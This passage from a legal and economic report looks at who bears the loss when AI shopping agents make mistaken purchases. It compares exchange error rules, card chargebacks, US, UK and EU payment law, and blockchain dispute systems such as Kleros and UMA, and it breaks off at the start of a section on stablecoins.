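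| Reference price or event | Normal trading hours | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities affected within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities affected within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

A FINRA officer generally has to act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade, and no later than the start of trading the next day. In smaller incidents, the officer can also consider other factors, such as news about the company or a system malfunction. During normal hours, these percentages now apply to only a few trades, because most listed shares have automatic price bands meant to prevent extreme trades.

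The case of Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, shows how little fault matters under these rules. On August 1, 2012, while processing 212 small customer orders, its software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, according to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator. NPR reported that the New York Stock Exchange canceled trades in only six stocks, where the price was at least 30% away from that day's opening price. Most of the trades stood, though Knight clearly hadn't intended them. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that clear rules on which trades could be canceled had given the market certainty (CMS's *SEC* (2012)).

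### What agent-made deals lack

Exchange rules work because they have a reference price, a short deadline and one authority to make the decision. Most deals between AI agents lack at least one of these.

Identical shares trade constantly, so an exchange always has a recent price for comparison. An online marketplace could calculate a recent price for a popular mug. A price comparison would not help the traveler, though, because the problem was the connection, and $480 was a normal fare. It would not help the jar companies either, since they disagree about a phrase.

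A short deadline lets other traders rely on their purchases. It also stops anyone from waiting to see how prices move before claiming a mistake. Thirty minutes is reasonable for professionals who watch their trades, but the traveler didn't notice the bad connection for two days. A marketplace could send the principal a summary of each order immediately and count the deadline from then.

If an AI agent buys from an independent shop's website, there may be no authority that both sides have accepted. A marketplace could take that role, but it should state its rule clearly in its terms and give the decision to someone with no stake in the sale. In *Quoine*, the platform canceled trades that its own error had caused, under a rule that it had failed to make part of the contract. A marketplace could include in its conditions the model terms that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are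 drafting, and UNCITRAL's article 8 expressly leaves room for platform rules that reverse erroneous trades.

### One hundred mugs instead of ten

If the order for 100 mugs otherwise binds the customer, the rules give different answers:

| Rule | Can the customer cancel? |
|---|---|
| UETA section 10, uniform text | Not under the second paragraph, because the AI agent made the error |
| UETA section 10, Stern and Greenwood's reading | Yes, if the agent offered no chance to correct the order and the customer returns all 100 mugs |
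| Restatement section 153 | Yes, if the shop had reason to know of the mistake and the customer did not bear the risk |
| UNCITRAL article 8 | Yes, if the customer could not reasonably have expected the order and the shop should have known that |
| Majority test in *Quoine* | Probably not, unless the people behind the shop's software meant to exploit such errors |
| Mance's test in *Quoine* | Yes, if a reasonable seller would have recognized the mistake at once |
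| Exchange-style price rule | No, because $20 was the normal price |

Small details matter a lot under the tests that depend on what the shop should have known. An order for 100 mugs might surprise the shop if it came from a private apartment rather than a café, especially if the shop's other household customers buy six at most. A delivery note that mentions a dinner for 10 would be stronger evidence that the shop should have noticed the mistake. The customer should complain before the shop sends the mugs, since a court will be more willing to undo a sale that has cost the shop almost nothing.

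The exchange-style rule fails here because it applies only to wrong prices, and this agent bought the wrong quantity. Knight had much the same problem on a larger scale. A marketplace for AI agents would need a rule about quantities too. For example, it could let customers cancel any order more than five times larger than their biggest previous one, until the seller ships it or 24 hours pass. New customers have no previous orders, so the marketplace would have to compare their first order with what similar customers usually buy.

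Such a rule would cost a mug seller little, because the seller could still sell the mugs to someone else. It would be riskier for concert tickets and other goods whose prices change quickly. A buyer could deliberately order too many, then call the order a mistake if the price fell. For those goods, the marketplace would need a deadline of minutes, or would have to ask the customer to confirm any unusually large order before accepting it.

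## Getting the money back through chargebacks

A buyer who has the right to cancel a contract still has to recover the money. The traveler with the useless $480 ticket could ask the travel site for a refund or sue it, but a chargeback is usually easier, because the bank that issued the card reverses the payment through the card network. The bank applies the network's rules and consumer law, which differ from contract law. The traveler could therefore get a refund even if the contract is binding, or be refused one even if it isn't.

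The sauce maker has no such option because it pays by bank transfer. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that a business is generally bound by a payment order, even one nobody authorized, if its bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith.

### From complaint to ruling

A chargeback involves two banks. The *issuer* gave the buyer the card, and the *acquirer* handles the merchant's card payments. The usual sequence is:

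1. The cardholder complains to the issuer. For most Visa disputes the deadline is 120 days after the payment, or after the expected delivery date if something never arrived.
2. The issuer picks a reason from the network's list. Visa's condition 10.4 covers online purchases that the cardholder denies authorizing. Other conditions cover goods that never came, goods that did not match their description, and canceled orders.
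3. The network takes the money back from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant and adds a fee. The issuer usually gives the cardholder a provisional credit.
4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence. Visa generally allows 30 days and Mastercard 45, though acquirers often want the evidence sooner.
5. The issuer reviews the evidence. If it is convinced, it charges the cardholder again. If not, the banks exchange a last round of arguments, called pre-arbitration.
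6. Either bank can then ask the network to rule. Network staff read the file without a hearing, and the losing bank pays fees of several hundred dollars, which an acquirer normally passes on to its merchant.

Visa shortens this sequence for fraud disputes, where the merchant's evidence goes straight into pre-arbitration. The network's ruling is final only between the banks, so a merchant that loses can still sue the buyer for the price, although few would do so for $480.

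The reason chosen in step 2 determines which evidence matters. In a fraud dispute, the merchant tries to prove that the cardholder took part. According to TinyFish's *The dispute file is the spec*, Visa accepts proof that the merchant verified the cardholder's identity, that the goods went to a verified address, or that the device and card match an earlier undisputed purchase. If the buyer complains that the goods did not match their description, the issuer compares the goods with the listing, and the buyer's identity hardly matters.

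Authentication can also determine who pays for fraud. If the issuer confirmed the buyer's identity at checkout, for example with a one-time code, the issuer usually bears the loss instead of the merchant. According to FBT Gibbons, another law firm, purchases by AI agents can fail at this step. They come from a data center, with no typing or screen movements, so the issuer's software requests a code that the agent cannot receive. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to fix this by letting merchants check that an agent is approved and linked to a known customer.

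### Why it is cheap, and how buyers abuse it

Chargebacks are cheap because hardly anyone investigates the disputes, and no court could handle a $30 claim as cheaply. The buyer fills in a form and pays nothing, and the standard categories let bank staff decide most cases from a few documents. Often the bank does not pursue the dispute at all. PYMNTS's *Visa Puts AI at Core of Dispute Management Strategy* reports that issuers write off a third of dispute inquiries as losses. Merchants can also concede automatically through Visa's Rapid Dispute Resolution, which refunds buyers under rules the merchant sets, before a complaint becomes a chargeback. *payabl. and Visa launch dispute resolution tool for merchants* (Albu, 2026) describes the tool's launch on one payment company's platform.

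Chargebacks also make it easy for buyers to lie. Some deny purchases that they made themselves, which the industry calls *first-party misuse* or friendly fraud. In 2023 Visa made it easier for merchants to defeat such claims by showing earlier undisputed purchases on the same card with matching details, such as the device or delivery address. Visa predicted that the change could save small businesses over $1 billion in five years.

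Purchases by AI agents will probably weaken this defense. An agent that runs on its provider's servers may share its device details with thousands of other customers, and if it picks a shop the buyer has never used, the shop has no earlier purchases to match. Buyers will also mistakenly report real purchases as fraud more often. Visa's *Other Fraud* lists a confusing merchant name among the usual causes of fraud disputes, and people are less likely to recognize a shop that their agent chose.

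Since November 25, Shopify has given its merchants more evidence for contesting chargebacks on agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a card issuer may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

### Visa's rules for AI agents

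Visa released a framework for payments by AI agents on April 18, 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. Goodwin and TinyFish describe its main requirements. An agent provider must:

- register with Visa
- verify the cardholder's identity before storing a card, and get consent to create the substitute card number that the agent will use
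- keep its agreement with the cardholder for as long as the relationship lasts
- make sure the agent buys only on criteria that the cardholder defined, under instructions with a disclosed expiration date
- keep each order confirmation for at least 120 days, showing the goods, the total price, the currency and the merchant's contact details

In return, the cardholder is responsible for what the agent does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to a clause quoted in TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*. The provider must get the cardholder to acknowledge this responsibility.

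The clause makes a fraud dispute very hard to win for someone who gave an agent their card, because a buyer who is treated as having made the purchase can hardly deny taking part in it. But the rule about cardholder-defined criteria favors the buyer when an agent breaks its limit. A $520 purchase under a $500 instruction violates Visa's requirements, and the buyer could argue that they are responsible only for agent purchases that the rules allow. Visa's rules also bind its member banks, which Visa calls its "financial institution clients", so the rules cannot take away cardholders' rights under federal law. Goodwin adds that a provider that complies will probably avoid network fines but can still face claims from its own customers.

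The 120-day period for keeping records is too short for travel. Suppose someone's agent books an August flight in January and the airline never provides it. The buyer's 120 days to complain start in August, but the agent provider may have deleted the order confirmation by then.

Neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to have added a dispute reason for an agent's mistake. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* found none in Mastercard's public guide of May 2026. *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), an August list by the card processor Marqeta of changes the networks planned for the autumn, does not include one either, although it mentions that Visa is retiring an old dispute condition. The list is weak evidence because it covers changes that could affect Marqeta's systems, and a new reason could come later. FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public transaction rules did not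 mention AI agents, so banks have to apply rules written for stored cards.

A buyer with a genuine complaint about an agent must either claim that they did not authorize the purchase, which is false, or claim that the merchant broke its promise, which blames the wrong company. A new dispute category would let buyers describe the problem accurately, but it would not settle who covers the loss. The chargeback system moves money between the buyer's bank and the merchant's bank, and the agent provider is not part of it. Visa already requires providers to register, so it could make covering losses from their agents' errors a condition of registration.

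### What US law counts as unauthorized

Federal law gives US cardholders rights that do not depend on the card networks. Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a consumer's liability for unauthorized payments is usually capped at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards. The networks' own "zero liability" policies generally reduce that liability to nothing.

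The two regulations define an unauthorized payment differently:

- Under Regulation Z, a credit card payment is unauthorized if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit from it.
- Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority, and the consumer received no benefit. But this excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorized.

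Regulation E's test is more generous to consumers because only actual authority counts, and an agent that overspends its limit lacks it, but the exclusion removes most of that advantage. Goodwin reads the exclusion as creating a presumption that the transfer was authorized, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. FBT Gibbons concludes more cautiously that if an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, the purchase "may not be unauthorized".

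Regulation Z also lets credit card holders dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept, or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. They must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and the issuer has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute. Regulation E has no equivalent rule for these disputes.

| What happened | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card (Regulation E) |
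|---|---|---|
| The agent spent $520 under a $500 limit that the seller could not see | Probably authorized, because the agent had apparent authority | Probably authorized, because the buyer gave the agent access |
| The agent spent $520, and the seller had received the signed $500 limit | Probably unauthorized, because the seller knew the limit | Probably still authorized, for the same reason |
| The agent spent $480 on a useless ticket | Authorized, but the buyer can argue that the seller did not deliver as agreed | Authorized, with no right to dispute the quality of the purchase |

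In the second row, a signed mandate can protect a credit card holder by defeating apparent authority, but a debit card holder with the same mandate may get nothing, because the exclusion depends on who had access to the account, not on what the seller knew. A debit card holder's best argument is that they never gave the agent the card, only a substitute number restricted to purchases under $500.

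Both definitions also assume that a *person* other than the consumer made the payment, and an AI agent is not a person. A bank could argue that the agent is only a tool, so the consumer made every payment and none was unauthorized. The consumer could reply that the agent provider is the other person. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes both regulations, has not addressed agents' errors directly, according to FBT Gibbons. In August 2025 the Bureau began reconsidering who may access a consumer's financial data as their representative, and whether that representative must act in the consumer's interest. Its decision could restrict which companies offer buying agents, but would not settle who pays when a filter is wrong.

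Some banks are avoiding the question by not letting agents use ordinary cards. JPMorgan Chase, for example, blocks AI agents from shopping with credit cards that customers give them (PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026)).

### The UK and the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank has to prove that they did consent, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day.

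The seller's reasonable beliefs don't matter under this test. A traveler in London who set a £500 limit therefore has a better argument against a £520 charge than a traveler in New York, especially if the bank recorded the limit. The argument would probably fail if the traveler had agreed to treat every payment made with the agent's card number as approved.

These rules offer little help when an agent chooses badly but stays within the limit. Payers can reclaim some payments that a merchant initiated, but only if they had not approved the exact amount and it was more than they could reasonably have expected. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 gives British credit card holders another route. It makes the card company liable alongside the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. That would help a traveler whom the travel site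 misled, but not one whose own agent chose badly. Section 75 also requires a link between the cardholder, the lender and the seller, which an agent provider could break by collecting the money and paying the seller itself.

### American Express's promised cover

In April 2026, American Express promised protection against registered agents' errors on its US credit cards, which fills a gap in the other networks' rules. An executive gave This Week in Fintech the example of a cardholder who asks for a flight once the price drops below some threshold. American Express would store that instruction and use it to help approve the payment. This would give it a record of what the shopper authorized, which banks otherwise cannot see.

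American Express requires the cardholder to first try to return the purchase, if possible. It will then pay the full amount and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. It can review and verify each claim, and it can change the terms at any time. Cardholders can still file ordinary disputes.

In May 2026 American Express still described the cover as a future offering and had not published the full terms or a list of registered agents, so cardholders should check whether the cover has started before they rely on it. American Express can promise this more easily than Visa because it runs its network and also issues many of its own cards. Visa would need many separate banks to agree, or a rule that binds them all.

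### Who should bear the loss?

Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of losses among merchants, issuers and agent platforms as largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond straightforward fraud. Visa's consultants write that purchases without a human present need new liability frameworks. Each of four parties could arguably bear the loss.

Cardholders choose the agent and write its instructions, and if they pay for its errors, they have a reason to set clear limits and read the confirmation. But they cannot test the software, and an agent can misread even a careful instruction.

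The merchant often pays now, because a successful chargeback takes the money from its account. It profited from the sale, and it should pay if its listing was wrong. It is a poor choice to bear the loss if it delivered exactly what the agent ordered, since it could not see the customer's instruction to the agent and cannot fix the agent. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift this risk to the agent platform by contract, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power. Merchants that expect to lose these disputes will charge more or block agents.

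The agent provider can do the most to prevent errors. It sees complaints from all its users, and it can add a confirmation step or change the software. It can also spread the cost of errors across all purchases. If one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong and the average loss is $480, covering every loss costs 48 cents per purchase. The main objection to making the provider pay is that buyers would blame the agent whenever they regretted a purchase. A provider could respond by asking buyers to approve every order, which would remove much of the product's value.

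The card network or issuer can spread losses even more widely, and it already has staff who decide disputes. But it has little influence over how well the agent works unless it can recover the money from the provider.

The provider should generally pay when its agent breaks a clear instruction or makes a choice no competent human assistant would make. Buyers should bear the cost of ordinary disappointments, such as a hotel less charming than they had hoped. Someone would still have to judge what a competent assistant would do, but merchants would no longer pay for mistakes they could not have prevented.

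Providers' terms may not allow this. OpenAI's general US terms from December 2024, which predate its shopping agents, supplied the service "as is" and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, half the price of the ticket. A promise like American Express's would therefore be worth more to that user than a strong legal claim against the provider.

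### The flight case under each set of rules

Goodwin uses almost the same example and suggests that the user could dispute the charge as unauthorized, since a usable ticket was an implicit condition. That argument is reasonable against the agent provider but much weaker against the bank.

| Rules | Likely result for the traveler |
|---|---|
| Visa, as fraud | Loses, because the traveler is responsible for the agent's purchase |
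| Visa, as not matching its description | Probably loses, because the site showed the correct times |
| Regulation Z (credit card) | Probably loses, but has a real argument |
| Regulation E (debit card) | Loses, because the traveler gave the agent access |
| UK section 75 | Loses, unless the site misdescribed the trip |
| American Express's promised cover | Loses, because the agent followed the recorded instruction |

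Under Regulation Z, the traveler can argue that they never accepted this ticket, and that the seller did not deliver the trip it agreed to provide because nobody could complete it. The first argument is difficult because the regulation refers to goods or services not accepted by the consumer "or the consumer's designated agent", and the travel site will reply that the traveler designated an agent and the agent accepted. The second argument is stronger if the site combined the flights itself. Airlines publish minimum connection times for airports, so a site that sells a shorter connection as a single trip has arguably promised something it cannot deliver.

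If a customer books at least a week before departure, US rules require the airline either to allow cancellation without a penalty within 24 hours or to hold the fare for that long. Many travel sites offer something similar. The traveler noticed the problem after two days, so a message from the agent on the day of the booking could have saved the traveler $480.

### When the travel site should contest the claim

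Suppose the traveler complains to the bank anyway. The travel site can refund the $480 immediately, or it can let the chargeback go ahead and contest it. Assume that a chargeback costs the site a $20 fee, win or lose, and that preparing the evidence takes $50 of staff time. Contesting makes sense if the expected recovery is greater than $70, which means the site's chance of winning must be above 70/480, or about 15%.

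Arbitration by the network is riskier. If it takes another $50 of work and the loser pays $500, the site should continue only if 480*p* is greater than 50 + 500(1 − *p*), where *p* is its chance of winning. This means *p* must be above 56%.

| Amount in dispute | Chance needed to contest the chargeback | Chance needed to go to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
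| $480 | 15% | 56% |
| $5,000 | 1.4% | 10% |

If the traveler claims fraud, the site should contest the chargeback, because it will quite likely win with records of the registered agent and its order. The site should probably also contest a complaint about the description, unless it sold a connection shorter than the airport's minimum connection time, in which case it should refund the money early.

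The figures leave out the cost of a high chargeback rate, which is another reason to give refunds. Goodwin warns that merchants with high rates risk penalties or the loss of their card processing, and a chargeback can count toward the rate even if the merchant wins. A site close to its limit might sensibly refund a $480 claim that it had a 50% chance of defeating. Buyers who know this can make weak claims and still get refunds.

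## What smart contracts and blockchain courts have shown

Chargebacks don't help a buyer whose AI agent pays in a *stablecoin*, a digital token whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. Stablecoins move on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and no bank can reverse a transfer once they have recorded it. People have used programs to carry out deals on blockchains for about a decade and still have disputes, although early enthusiasts expected the programs to work so exactly that nobody would want a reversal. Several projects have therefore built private courts to settle these disputes.

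### Why automatic deals still go wrong

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them when coded conditions are met. Huang and Harrington, in *From Code to Court and Beyond*, give the example of travel insurance that pays out automatically when the airline cancels a flight.

Bushansky (2026), in *Smart Contracts*, argues that automatic, simultaneous execution may be the "holy grail" of reliability in digital commerce, because neither side can take what it was promised and then refuse to perform. This is true of swaps of one token for another, since the program can move both tokens in a single step or move neither. Simultaneous execution does not help much with the jar contract, because a program can hold the $12,000 but not the 10,000 jars.

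Even when a deal is entirely digital, the program may not do what its programmers intended. *Transactional Scripts in Contract Stacks* (Cohney and Hoffman, 2020) describes Lockdrop, a program that held nearly $300 million of investors' money in 2019. One line checked that the balance of a newly created account equaled the amount just sent to it. Anyone could have made that check fail, and permanently frozen the program, by sending a little money to the next account's address in advance. Professional auditors had reviewed the code, but someone else found the error before it did any harm.

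Programs can also omit promises that people made in words. Cohney and Hoffman recall their earlier audit of token sales, mostly from the 2017 boom. In 36 of the sales, promoters promised "vesting" restrictions, which delay when insiders get their tokens. In 25 of those, the auditors found no such restriction in the code.

The other weakness is that a program on a blockchain cannot directly access the outside world. To get a fact such as whether an airline canceled a flight, it needs an *oracle*, a person or service that supplies it, and the program will act on the oracle's report even if the report is false. The trading platform Synthetix once relied on a corrupted price from an outside source, and a user's bot made a trade worth as much as $1 billion on paper. The user gave up the profit for an undisclosed reward. Cohney and Hoffman think Synthetix would probably have had to bear the loss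 under contract law, partly because a comment in its code described the prices as the "current market value". But that comment arguably supports Synthetix, since a corrupted price is not a market value.

### The DAO

The first big test came in 2016. Investors had put about $170 million of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into The DAO, a program that was supposed to work as a venture capital fund without managers. In June someone noticed that it paid out withdrawals before it reduced the investor's balance. The attack worked roughly like this:

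1. The attacker's program asked The DAO for the attacker's share.
2. The DAO sent the ether.
3. The arrival of the ether triggered the attacker's program, which immediately asked again.
4. The DAO had not yet reduced the balance, so it paid again.

With a balance of 10 ether, 20 rounds would pay out 200. The attacker took about $55 million.

The DAO's programmers knew about this kind of attack. Days before the attack, they had fixed part of the code, but the fix was incomplete. They had also added a comment explaining that a malicious recipient could no longer collect repeatedly, and told investors that no funds were at risk.

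Ethereum's developers and users reversed the theft without a court. The DAO's rules kept the attacker from spending the stolen ether for several weeks, and the developers used that time to write an update that moved the ether into a refund program. Most users adopted the update in July, and investors could get their ether back. A minority refused on principle and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. This remedy is not available to most victims, because the DAO held roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence and users would not rewrite a blockchain to refund a $480 ticket.

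Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an open letter that the ether was theirs under the terms of the smart contract. The argument has some basis, because The DAO's organizers had told users that the code governed. Cohney and Hoffman reject it. They think courts should generally prefer the words, including programmers' comments, when words and code conflict, and should interpret narrowly any clause that tries to reverse this preference. One of their reasons is that English is easier to read than code, so a seller could otherwise promise something in English and cancel that promise in the code.

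AI agents weaken that reason, because they can read code about as easily as English. A seller could argue that the buyer's agent examined the program and accepted whatever it did. Courts should still prefer the words over the code in most cases, because the principal will probably have seen only the words, and The DAO shows that even the people who wrote a program can be wrong about what it does.

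### How a Kleros jury decides

Kleros, which launched on Ethereum in 2018, replaces the judge with a paid jury of strangers. In its escrow, a dispute goes like this:

1. The buyer pays into a program that names Kleros as the decider. If the buyer accepts the delivery or lets the deadline pass, the program pays the seller.
2. If the two sides disagree, the money stays where it is, and they pay a fee for the jury.
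3. People who want to be jurors *stake* PNK, Kleros's own token, which means that they lock it up and can lose some of it. The program draws jurors at random, usually three at first. A larger stake gives a better chance of selection, and one person can get more than one seat.
4. The jurors read the evidence and vote for one of the outcomes on a list.
5. Jurors who voted with the majority share the fees, plus the tokens that the minority loses.
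6. Either side can pay for an appeal to a larger jury, first of seven and then of 15. The final jury's decision also determines which of the earlier jurors get paid.

Suppose each juror in the flight case risks $20 of tokens, and the fee is $10 per juror. Two jurors vote to refund the traveler and one votes for the travel site. The juror in the minority loses $20 and gets no fee. The other two split that $20 and the $30 in fees, so each gains $25. If all three had agreed, each would have gained only $10.

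The program never checks whether the majority was right. The idea behind the payments comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing the most obvious answer. If the truth is the obvious answer, jurors who want to match each other will vote for it.

In an easy case, a seller promised a new phone and the photos show a cracked one. A juror thinks each of the other two jurors is 80% likely to vote for a refund.

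| Other two jurors | Chance | Payoff for voting "refund" | Payoff for voting "no refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote "refund" | 64% | $10 | −$20 |
| They split | 32% | $25 | $25 |
| Both vote "no refund" | 4% | −$20 | $10 |
| Expected payoff | | $13.60 | −$4.40 |

In this example, the honest vote has the higher expected payoff. In the flight case, though, the traveler's best evidence might be on page nine of an airport's rules about changing terminals. A juror who reads that far may decide that nobody could have made the connection, but also expect the others to stop at the listing, which showed both flight times correctly. If each of the others is 80% likely to vote against a refund, the payoffs switch. The juror would lose an average of $4.40 by voting for the refund, which they believe is right, and gain an average of $13.60 by voting against it.

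Rewarding jurors for agreeing with each other therefore encourages honest votes when the evidence is easy to find and points clearly one way, but it encourages them to guess how the others will vote when the evidence is obscure or the question is vague. Appeals can help, because a juror who expects a later jury to read page nine has a reason to vote honestly. But three rounds would cost $250 in fees, more than half the price of the ticket.

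The payments also give jurors little reason to work hard. In the phone case, a juror who flips a coin still expects to make $4.60. Reading the file is worth an extra $9, but a juror who assumes that buyers usually win gets the same $9 without reading it. Kleros (2026) is studying payments that would discourage this "lazy voting" by putting less of a juror's stake at risk in ambiguous disputes and more in clear ones.

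Someone might also try to control a jury by buying tokens. A person with 40% of the tokens staked in a court would control a jury of three about 35% of the time, but a jury of 15 only 21% of the time. With 60% of the tokens, they would control the smaller jury 65% of the time and the larger one 79% of the time. Larger juries on appeal thus protect the parties only while honest jurors hold most of the stake. Kleros therefore pays people just for staking. In October 2025, 35.72% of tokens were staked, according to its monthly report on *KIP-66*, the program behind these payments. But jurors divide their stakes among many courts, so a majority in a small court could cost much less than a majority of all staked tokens.

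The jar dispute would be awkward for Kleros, because its jurors vote from a list and can choose a figure between the two companies' positions only if the list includes it. Kleros is researching votes on numbers, such as the size of a partial refund, and how easily someone could manipulate these votes.

### Kleros's cases, and an award in Mexico

By its own figures, Kleros appears to be a small court that mostly hears one kind of case. By early 2026 its Curation Court had handled 508 disputes, 235 of them in 2025. These disputes are about whether an entry belongs on a list, such as a list of labeled blockchain addresses, rather than whether someone broke a contract. Consumer disputes are rarer. Kleros had decided nearly 120 cases for Lemon, an Argentine financial app, and nearly 15 for the consumer protection office in the city of Junín. A pilot with the Supreme Court of Mendoza province added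 three. A test version of Kleros's next court reached 100 cases in September 2025 (Kleros, 2025). Developers were still simplifying that court's code the following spring, according to a May update (Kleros, 2026).

If the disputed money is in escrow, the smart contract can carry out the jury's decision itself. Otherwise, someone has to persuade a court to enforce it. In *How to Enforce Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?*, Virues describes a common view that a decision will probably be unenforceable if there is no smart contract to carry it out. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* describes a Mexican lease that got around this problem by requiring an ordinary arbitrator to send the dispute to Kleros and incorporate its decision into the award.

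The arbitrator referred the case on November 3, 2020. Three jurors had decided it by November 23, and the arbitrator issued a signed award in Guadalajara four days later. On May 28, 2021, a Mexican court granted enforcement.

This is weaker support for blockchain juries than it sounds. The court enforced an arbitrator's award, and the part of the award that stated the decision did not mention Kleros. According to a reader's comment under the Wolters Kluwer post, the tenant apparently did not resist. Nobody asked the court to decide whether an arbitrator may hand the merits of a case to anonymous jurors who earn money by agreeing with each other.

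Still, keeping a human arbitrator is sensible, and Kleros now presents this "hybrid model" on its website. Wolters Kluwer's *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention* uses Belgium's experience to explain why businesses might prefer it. Belgium once effectively freed some arbitrations from review by its courts, hoping to attract more of them. Most businesses stayed away because they couldn't turn to those courts if an arbitration went wrong, and Belgium repealed the reform in 1998.

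Since August 2025, Argentina has also allowed private bodies accepted by the government to rule on consumer complaints against companies that opt in. A ruling is binding if the consumer accepts it. Kleros describes such rulings as having legal force comparable to a court's, which is a generous reading because the government, the company and the consumer must all agree to the process or its result.

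### What UMA's voters decided on Polymarket

Polymarket is a site where people bet stablecoins on real events. Its betting contracts need an oracle to report the outcome, and many use UMA. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. If nobody objects within a short period, the answer stands. If people keep objecting, holders of UMA's token vote. As in Kleros, voters who match the result earn more than those who don't. But UMA doesn't draw voters at random as Kleros does, so large holders can vote with all their staked tokens in every dispute.

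In March 2025, UMA resolved a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's minerals deal before April. It ruled "yes", although the two governments did not sign until April 30. Trading in the bet had reached about $7 million. One token holder reportedly cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes, through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds because it did not think the market had failed.

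A quarter of the votes is not a majority, so many other people must have voted "yes" too. Some may have believed "yes" was correct, while others may have expected it to win and not wanted to lose money by voting against it. The two groups look the same in the vote count.

The bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025 was harder to settle. In June, Zelensky came to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. Others pointed out that the outfit did not look much like a conventional suit. The market had more than $200 million of trading, and the voters decided "no". In the minerals vote, the voters got a fairly clear fact wrong, but this dispute was about the meaning of a word, much like the jar companies' dispute over "reasonable". A better definition of "suit" might have solved it, though more honest voters would not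 have.

UMA's voters can also bet on the questions they decide. In the phone example, a juror could expect to gain $18 by voting honestly, but a juror who had bet $1,000 on the other answer would have a much stronger reason to vote dishonestly. Courts exclude judges who have money at stake, but people known only by their blockchain addresses are difficult to exclude.

In August 2025, UMA's token holders voted to let only an approved list of experienced users propose answers for Polymarket. This should reduce careless and premature proposals. The change left the final vote with the token holders, so it did little about concentrated voting power or conflicts of interest.

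### Attempts to connect code with law

Lawyers have tried to give decisions like these a legal basis in advance. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and officials, published its Digital Dispute Resolution Rules in 2021. Parties can adopt the rules with a single sentence, which can be inside a program. An outcome is legally binding if the parties chose a system that automatically selects a person, panel or AI agent to decide and then carries out the decision. Other disputes go to arbitrators, who aim to decide within 30 days. If the arbitrators have been given a working digital key, they can move or cancel the disputed assets without going to court.

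Arbitration institutions are preparing for these cases too. On July 29, 2026, the American Arbitration Association announced a panel to hear them (*AAA Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*). Naming an established institution is a simple way for a company to make sure that somebody can decide a dispute its program was not written to handle.

The proposal that deals most directly with AI agents is the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol. Stone (2026) submitted it as a draft, *ADRP*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the Task Force has not adopted this one, which expires in March 2027.

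Stone's main point is that proving what an agent did does not prove that it did what the principal wanted. The draft therefore uses code to check whether a signature is valid, whether an agent's authority had expired and whether an order broke a stated limit. Arbitrators decide whether the work was good enough, what an unclear instruction meant, and whether a purchase that met every condition was still unfit for its purpose. An AI agent can flag a problem, but only its principal can file a dispute.

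In Stone's example, a small business tells its agent to book a hotel in Portland. The agent pays $250 for a room in Portland, Maine, but the business meant Portland, Oregon. Nobody had written any conditions that code could check, so a panel of AI arbitrators hears the case. The panel finds the agent's choice reasonable and the instruction ambiguous. It returns $175 to the business and gives the hotel $75.

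The division is hard to justify. The hotel sold the room in Maine that it had offered, and it had no reason to know that the guest wanted Oregon. Under the law of mistake, the business would probably have to pay the full $250. As with chargebacks, the agent provider pays nothing, although its software chose the wrong city.

Two passages in the draft contradict each other on the flight case. The protocol covers only deals between US businesses, so suppose the traveler's employer bought the ticket. The ticket met the conditions on price, date and destination. One passage has code settle a dispute automatically if the purchase passes every check, which would presumably mean paying the travel site. The other sends purchases that are "formally compliant but unfit" to arbitrators. Both passages cover the employer's claim. Arbitrators should decide it, since a purchase can pass every check just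 because the traveler forgot to limit connection times.

### Paying with stablecoins

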